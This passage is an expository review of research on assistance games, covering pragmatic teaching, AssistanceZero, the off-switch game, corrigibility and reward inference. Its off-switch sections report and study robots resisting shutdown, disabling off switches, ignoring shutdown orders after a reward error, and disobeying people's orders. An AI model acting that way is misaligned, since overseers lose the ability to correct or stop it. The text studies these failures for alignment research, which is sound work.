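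Assistance games were new in treating the person as a player. In the hidden-goal model, the user is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy for each goal, so they have no reason to change what they do for the assistant's benefit. In an assistance game, the person may accept a worse result now to inform the robot about their goal. Dragan and colleagues had seen something like this in 2013, when people steering HERB learned to exaggerate their reaches. In an assistance game, that extra effort can be worthwhile because the robot can use what it learns to help the person better later.

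### Teaching and interpreting

If people teach, a robot should interpret their actions as teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, called the person's side of this pedagogic and the robot's side pragmatic. They replaced the perfectly rational person with a noisily rational one:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Q is the team's expected total reward after these actions, and it depends on the robot's belief b. An action that corrects the robot's belief therefore has a higher Q, and the person is more likely to choose it. But the robot's next belief depends on how likely the person was to choose each action, so the robot's beliefs and the person's choice probabilities have to be consistent. Fisac and colleagues found consistent solutions by working backwards from the end of the task.

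In one simulated cooking task, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that interprets the person's behavior literally, as if they were ignoring what the robot knows, fails to infer the right recipe.

With four recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. At β = 1, where the person made many more mistakes, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

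A person and a robot could follow any of several consistent conventions. If the person has a red button and a blue button, the robot could take red to mean "fetch the red object", but taking it to mean "fetch the blue object" would work equally well if both expected it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues expected that robots would need to do the same.

Pragmatic interpretation can also mislead a robot if the person is not teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that learns whether it may cross the grass by watching where a person walks. Suppose a literal person always uses the pavement if the grass is forbidden, and uses each route half the time if it is allowed. A robot that starts at 50% and sees them on the pavement should raise its belief that the grass is forbidden to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%.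 A pedagogic person would always cross the grass if it were allowed, to show that it is, so a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If the person was literal and happened to use the pavement when the grass was allowed, the pragmatic robot is certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan proved that one mismatch is never worse than the other. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that the two share. Then

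U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, and a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well as a literal person. A literal person with a pragmatic robot therefore does no better than any other pairing, so a robot that does not know which kind of person it is working with risks less by being literal.

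The next test used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. The participants crossed grids in which each of three tile colours was either safe or cost them points. Some were told that another person would learn from their route. The literal robot inferred the right reward more often in both groups, though the difference was not statistically significant for those trying to teach.

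One reason may be that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. The results from real people are the best evidence here about how people teach, and they go against the simulated results that favoured pragmatic robots.

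In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac reply that a literal robot can make itself impossible to correct. In their block-building example, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top. If a literal robot starts with belief b in the first shape and sees a perfectly rational person put a block at the side, its belief rises to

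2b / (1 + b).

This is the same calculation as for the pavement. If b is 0.3, the probability of the first shape is 46%, so the robot still builds the second. Putting the block on top would not help either, since that is evidence for the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the first shape can do nothing at that step to prevent the mistake. But a pragmatic robot treats a block placed at the side as a deliberate signal and switches to the first shape.

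Lazarski and Fisac proved that a single round of pragmatic reasoning gives an optimal solution in games where the person has a suitably distinct action for each goal. They argue that pragmatic robots respond more to people even if the robot's model of the person is wrong. The trade-off is that a robot that responds strongly to signals will also respond strongly to actions that were not meant as signals.

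### People who are unsure or who disagree

The game assumes that the person knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a person who has to discover what they like by trying things. Their early choices are partly experiments, so a robot that treats them as evidence of settled preferences can misjudge what the person likes.

The original assistance game assumes a single person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches demonstrations from several people and then tries to maximise, for example, the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they may gain by demonstrating a preference they do not have. The paper applies a theorem about voting by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where the demonstrations matter little compared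 with what the robot does later. In that case, any deterministic method of choosing the robot's behaviour from the demonstrations must let one person decide, allow only two outcomes, or leave someone without a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If the demonstrations also affect people's own rewards, people have less reason to mislead the robot, because doing so lowers the reward they get while demonstrating.

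### Solving larger games

The reduction to a POMDP made assistance games easier to solve in theory, but the coordinator still has to choose among a huge number of rules. With |A_H| human actions, |A_R| robot actions and |Θ| possible rewards, the number of choices at each step is

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|.

With three actions each and six recipes, that is 3⁶ × 3, or 2,187.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to reduce this to |A_R|, or three in the example. A planner that works backwards from the end already knows how the robot's plan will respond to each human action. Since the person knows θ, the planner can calculate the person's best action for each θ directly, without trying every rule. The value of a robot plan in state s, which here includes θ, is

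V(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of [average value of what follows a_H].

For a noisily rational person, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the person might take.

In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the time to find the best policy from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one could solve the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

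Some solutions used surprising signals. In one, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which a sandwich does not need, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Someone working alone would gain nothing by waiting, but here the robot can infer from it that the person does not want soup. A small pilot study suggested that people may teach this way, though Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

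These games were still tiny compared with most tasks people want help with. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each wrong change loses one.

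An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, and the score also depended on what the person did. Laidlaw and colleagues thought PPO was struggling to use this noisy signal to learn both what the person wanted and how to help at once.

AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible moves and their consequences. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules, but an assistant does not know how the person will respond or which blocks will earn points. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to produce four things from the history of the game:

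- promising actions for the assistant
- the future reward it can expect
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- the person's likely next action.

The third is an approximate belief about θ. The search uses the third and fourth to simulate what might happen next.

Training also needed a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several models with the recordings. Models trained only to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly, while models trained only to imitate people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning.

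Using a simulated person, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do without seeing the plan, much like software that autocompletes code. The other started as a copy of the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
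|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as when someone broke one or two wrong blocks and it broke the others itself.

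This is strong evidence that assistance games no longer have to be tiny. The evidence that they work better than the usual ways of training assistants is weaker, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, partly because people find it hard to judge a single move in Minecraft.

AssistanceZero also keeps the simulated person's policy fixed while it trains the assistant, as the earlier hidden-goal model did. The simulated person therefore teaches the assistant only as much as the people in the recordings did.

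### A limit on efficient learning

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, proved a limit on how well a person and an assistant can learn to work together. In their version of the assistance game, the two play many short rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward.

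Suppose a robot can bring a person one of three trays of food, but the person has only two buttons and so can ask for only two different trays. The person has six possible moods. Tray A suits moods 1 to 4, tray B suits 1, 2 and 5, and tray C suits 3, 4 and 6. B and C together suit all six moods, while A with either of the others suits only five, even though A suits the most moods on its own.

Checking every pair is easy with three trays, but hundreds of trays and buttons have far too many combinations to check. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem, and in 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that an efficient learning algorithm that exceeded this limit for assistance games could also be used to exceed it for maximum coverage. No efficient algorithm can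 therefore guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible reward over many rounds, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

The 63% figure comes from repeatedly adding the tray that suits the most new moods. With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best coverage. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that reach the 63% guarantee, but these specify the person's strategy as well as the assistant's, and real people would not follow them.

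The hard part is deciding what the buttons should mean, because once the person's policy is fixed, the assistant can easily calculate its best response in these one-turn rounds. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with AssistanceZero's success on ordinary houses with a fixed model of the person. Whether this kind of guarantee extends to long tasks in which the preference stays the same is still an open problem.

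### Language models

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a way to train a language model with an assistance game. Each message would be an action, and θ would be a written description of a task, shown to the user but hidden from the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would be given the real task.

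Other researchers have used the framework with existing language models, without further training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that decides whether to ask a question or act. A language model writes several guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers to possible questions and estimates how much each would improve the result.

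Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which of two things a user wants, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6. If asking the user settles the matter but reduces the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong action for the same reduction of 0.1, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96, so the assistant should act without asking. An assistant that only tried to reduce its uncertainty would miss this difference.

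On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. But language models simulated the users, and a language model also estimated how good each action would be, so the assistant still relied on a proxy reward.

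Like AssistanceZero, REVOIR uses a fixed model of the user. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* does not infer the user's goal.

None of this shows that an AI company has trained a released frontier model by solving an assistance game. The published methods for InstructGPT, Constitutional AI and DeepSeek's R1 use learned rewards or automatic checks instead. Companies keep many details of their training private, so public evidence cannot rule out the use of assistance games. Asking good questions does not prove that a model was trained this way, since developers can reward that behaviour directly.

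Even if a company did train a model this way, the game would describe the training but not necessarily how the finished model makes decisions. Malik and colleagues' planner explicitly uses a belief about θ in its calculations. A neural network that scores well in training may have learned to do something similar, or it may have learned behavior that works only for the users and tasks in its training.

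## Reward uncertainty as a reason to accept being switched off

A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried adjusting a machine's reward to make it corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down. The best they could get was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead treated the problem as a small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

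### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

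A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so the same is true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

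Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6. If the chances are instead 90% for +10 and 10% for −5, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9. Waiting is still better, but only by 0.5, because the robot is already fairly sure that the person would approve.

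In inverse reward design, uncertainty alone did not keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot with a fixed belief can plan for the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that planning this way assumes the robot cannot learn more about its reward. With an off switch, the robot can learn more, because the person's decision shows whether U is positive.

Waiting therefore has an advantage only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning, rather than a person, might disable the robot, and the robot stays on with probability p whatever U is, waiting is worth p × E[U]. That is never more than the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0.

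### People who press the switch by mistake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. In the second case above, waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 9 − 9.5ε,

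which falls below 8.5 once the person errs more than about 5% of the time. In the first case, waiting is worth 6 − 14ε, and the robot should keep waiting until the error rate reaches 43%. A robot that is unsure has a reason to defer even to an unreliable person, but a confident robot defers only to a reliable one.

The paper derives a general formula for a noisily rational person and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

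advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the person pressed the switch at random.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises their finding as showing that a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

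### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, made this reasoning part of a general proposal for AI in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, sets out its three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are.
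3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Pressing an off switch is human behaviour, so under these principles it is evidence that the machine was about to do something people did not want.

In one of Russell's examples, a software assistant is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user approves 60% of the time, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

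Russell regards the off-switch theorem as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, replies that the proof needs assumptions that real machines may not satisfy. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are misleading, because the assistant mishears or the user is not honest about what they want, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Even if errors are rarer than this, an assistant that is confident enough that the user wants the hotel still does better by not asking. Whether the assistant asks therefore depends on its prior, and designers who cannot specify the right reward may not be able to specify the right prior either.

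Neth also distinguishes deferring to the user from learning from the user's answer. An assistant that can hear the answer and then decide for itself never expects to do worse by listening. But if 2% of answers are misleading, it would book the hotel whatever the user said.

Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can make a machine avoid information because it might be misleading. This could be a problem for the cautious planning that inverse reward design relies on. But a cautious robot would still wait if the person were perfectly rational, because waiting would be at least as good as the alternatives for every possible value of U.

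### When disobedience is right

A robot that overrules a mistaken person may be doing what that person would want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) models a person who gives a robot an order at every step. The robot uses the orders to learn the person's reward, then decides whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person is not perfectly rational, the robot can do better than an obedient one by combining what it has learned from many orders. For example, if someone has ordered coffee on 20 mornings and then presses the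 button for soup, the robot may be right to make coffee. As the robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

This argument assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm, so Milli and colleagues recommended including too many features in the model rather than too few.

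They also proposed a way for a robot to detect missing features. Any single order is usually the best choice under some reward function, so a robot that adopts the reward that best explains an order should nearly always agree with it. In the test, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether it could find a reward that explained each one. Frequent failures suggested missing features, so the robot kept obeying. Similarly, Zurek and colleagues' later robot handed back control when none of its known goals explained the user's input.

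With this check, the simulated robot did better when features were missing and just as well when they were not. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Errors in the reward function or the prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that people most need an off switch when something else in the machine has gone wrong, and that the fault may include the part that is supposed to make it defer.

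In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It treats a shutdown order as a mistake, because under its reward function nobody would have a reason to give one. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the person's expected reward by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases combined can add.

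If engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch does not work, it will. Carey tried two changes to the reward:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot obey the command, but a robot without the error then wants to shut down too.
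- A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts.

The off-switch theorem still holds, but it applies only to a robot with the right reward function and prior. Milli and colleagues' check would also miss some errors. If the robot's software treated a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carried out the bad one, the robot would predict the person's orders perfectly and still do the wrong thing. For example, if the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

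Carey therefore recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a robot with a slight incentive to keep the module working. Carey left open how to create that incentive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single uncertain reward with several separate reward functions in a fixed order of priority, and proves that a small set of them is enough in a one-round version of the game.

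### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

In the first case, with a person who errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 5.3. If the robot can disable the switch and learn U by observing people, it will act only when U is positive, which is worth 6. A robot that expects to be able to do this later also has a reason to protect itself now. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference.

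If the robot learns U correctly, the person benefits too. The danger is that it finishes learning and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips but does not know which colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and then has nothing more to learn from them.

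Russell replied in the same post that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given every other possible preference a probability of zero. With a broader prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. It would also ask before continuing to observe people, since they might object, unless it was sure that observing was harmless. Russell added that the AI's final estimate need not be perfect. If maximising a slightly wrong reward gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

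Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop deferring once it expected no more useful evidence, even if it was still uncertain. He thought that any learning rule people currently know how to state would leave the AI's best estimate far from human values. If the rule were perfect, people could trust the AI to run things, but they still could not switch it off, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent.

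Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% refers to the outcome, and a small error in a reward function can lead to a very bad outcome, as with Alice's missing penalty for lava. Reward uncertainty still has some use despite the MIRI argument, because a robot that has something left to learn from people has a reason to defer to them, which gives its designers time to find mistakes. The designers cannot rely on that reason to last, so this objection leads back to Carey's point about getting the prior right.

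The two also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. Engineers train modern AI by adjusting a neural network until it performs well, which leaves no obvious place to put a probability distribution over human preferences. Russell expected future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program, such as the search used in AlphaZero. AssistanceZero later combined deep learning with search, although its experiments did not include an off switch.

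*The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Paul Christiano with an alternative, which is to reward deference directly in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. This approach needs no prior over human preferences, but it works only if the trained behaviour carries over to new situations.

### When the robot and the person see different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

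In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The assistant knows which version its deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
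| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, a person on version 1 should refuse, since the average payoff from running it is −1, and a person on version 2 should agree, since the average is +2. The pair's average payoff is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 code immediately and asks only about version 2 code. When asked, the person can then infer which code the assistant has and avoid the crash, which has a payoff of −5. The best policy for the assistant is therefore to act without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

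Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can report everything it has seen. But smaller improvements in the person's knowledge or the assistant's ability to report can make it defer less. In one game with three operating systems, the best assistant always asked when the person could see only the first digit of the version number, but asked about only one of the two kinds of code when the person could see the whole number. In another game, giving the assistant one more possible message changed it from always asking to almost never asking.

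In these examples, the assistant bypasses the person because doing so helps them. However, someone watching may be unable to tell whether the assistant had a good reason or a faulty prior. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed.

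### Correcting a robot during a task

People often want to redirect a robot without switching it off. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls a robot corrigible if the person can steer it to any of the possible goals, whatever it believed at the start. In the paper's block-building example, a literal robot fails this test if it initially gives the first shape a probability below one third.

The pragmatic robot passes by reasoning about how a person would try to influence a literal robot. Someone who wants the second shape could put the next block on top or at the side. Putting it on top makes a literal robot more likely to finish the shape correctly, so a perfectly rational person would always do that. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape. The person gives up nothing by sending either signal, because the pair can still complete the right shape, and the one-round theorem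 depends on this.

The theorem also assumes that people are perfectly rational, which matters most when the robot starts out badly wrong. Each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one. Suppose the pragmatic robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 1% and assumes β = 1 for the literal robot it reasons about. The paper's formulas then give someone who wants the second shape only about 0.017 points more for a block at the top than for one at the side. A block at the side will change the robot's mind only if the robot assumes that such a person would choose the top about 99% of the time, which requires a β of about 270 for the person. If the robot starts at 30%, the difference is about 0.68 points and a β of about 1 is enough. If it starts at zero because the first shape is not on its list, no signal will change its mind.

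Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only by computing this example, without human participants or a physical robot. The results on the off-switch game, Carey's faulty robots and the file-deleting assistant also come from theorems and calculations. Milli and colleagues' experiments used simulated people.

The closest evidence from real people covers only parts of the argument. Zurek and colleagues' study supports deferring when a robot's model does not fit. Milli and Dragan's results with real demonstrations give reason to doubt that people signal as precisely as the one-round theorem requires. Neither study included an off switch that the robot could disable.

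## One model for many kinds of feedback, and its errors

A person may show a robot how to carry a mug, push its arm away from a laptop, or switch it off. Researchers first developed a separate way to learn from each of these signals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that most of them fit a single formula, the noisily rational model, with a different set of options for each.

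### Every signal as a choice

To interpret a signal, the robot needs to know which options the person had. It also needs a rule ψ (psi), which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function, that turns each option into a robot trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press or a sentence. The formula is then

P(choice | reward) = exp(β × R(ψ(choice))) / [sum of exp(β × R(ψ(option))) over all the options].

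| Feedback | Options | Trajectory that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, smoothly deformed by that push |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |
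| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the rest of the planned path |

In a comparison the person sees both options, but in the other cases the robot has to work out what else the person could have done. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The formula accounts for this because its options include the other instructions the person could have given. The state of a room can also be evidence. If people have crossed it for months and the carpet is still pristine, they have probably been walking round the carpet on purpose.

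Jeon and colleagues also gave a reason for using the exponential. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best option by ε on average, as they would for someone who settles for "good enough". The noisily rational distribution has the greatest entropy of all probability distributions with that shortfall, so it adds no further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to one β. If the detour round the laptop is worth 2 and the straight path 1, β = 1 gives an average shortfall of 0.27 and β = 3 gives 0.05. But the formula leaves out the many things psychologists know about people's mistakes beyond their average size.

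### Two signals together

Because the same formula applies to every kind of feedback, a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the reward is 4 when coffee arrives, minus 1 for each metre of travel and b for each second above the laptop. The robot considers b = 0, 2 and 6 equally likely. It watches the person carry their own mug along the two-metre detour (reward 2) instead of the straight path (reward 3 − b).

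Later, the robot carries a mug along the straight path, and the person switches it off after half a metre, just short of the laptop. Continuing would have been worth 3 − b. Stopping there is worth −0.5 because the coffee never arrives. At β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

| b | Probability of the detour | Probability of switching off | Product | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
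| 2 | 73.1% | 18.2% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 86.7% |

The demonstration alone would leave the robot with a 37% belief that b = 2 and a 50% belief that b = 6, since a person would probably take the detour in either case. Switching the robot off means going without coffee, which makes sense only for someone who cares a lot about the laptop.

Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. That may be wrong if a person loses patience after showing the robot the detour and reaches for the switch sooner. The calculation also ignores that the person could have pushed the arm instead. Jeon and colleagues called the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice" and proposed treating it as another noisily rational choice.

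In a case study with a robot arm, they combined a proxy reward, an improved path and one comparison. With the proxy alone, many sets of reward weights fitted, and some of them brought the arm too close to a person in new scenes. With all three signals, every remaining set gave the right path in both the training and new scenes. In separate tests on grid worlds, demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning, which supports the order Palan and colleagues chose by hand. However, the feedback was generated from a known true reward, so these results do not show how well the method works with feedback from real people.

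The robot can also be wrong about which options the person has. Suppose the robot has not detected a chair that blocks the detour. The person carries the mug over the laptop because there is no other way, and the robot infers that they do not mind doing so. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. According to Skalse and Abate, such errors can be catastrophic.

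### Separating preferences from biases

The noisily rational model allows for random mistakes, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A robot that attributes the behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

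It would be convenient if a robot could learn both the preferences and the biases by watching for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a "planner" that turns any reward function into behaviour. If someone takes the detour every morning, at least three pairs fit perfectly:

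- They want to protect the laptop and plan well.
- They want the mug above the laptop for as long as possible and plan as badly as anyone could.
- They want nothing, and their planner produces the detour whatever the reward.

The third explanation works for any behaviour and any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. Watching the same person in several environments, as Cao and colleagues propose, does not help, because a planner can produce any behaviour there too.

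Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner together. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be used to compute it, and a few more lines of code then give a pair in which the person has no preferences and the planner simply produces that behaviour. This empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so simplicity does not distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

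A sensible explanation, on the other hand, has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the empty ones, but they did not prove this.

Reward inference may still be possible despite the theorem. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but if it is wrong, a robot cannot discover this just by watching more behaviour.

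### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as they could. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the robot knows the true reward in some of those tasks or the person is close to optimal.

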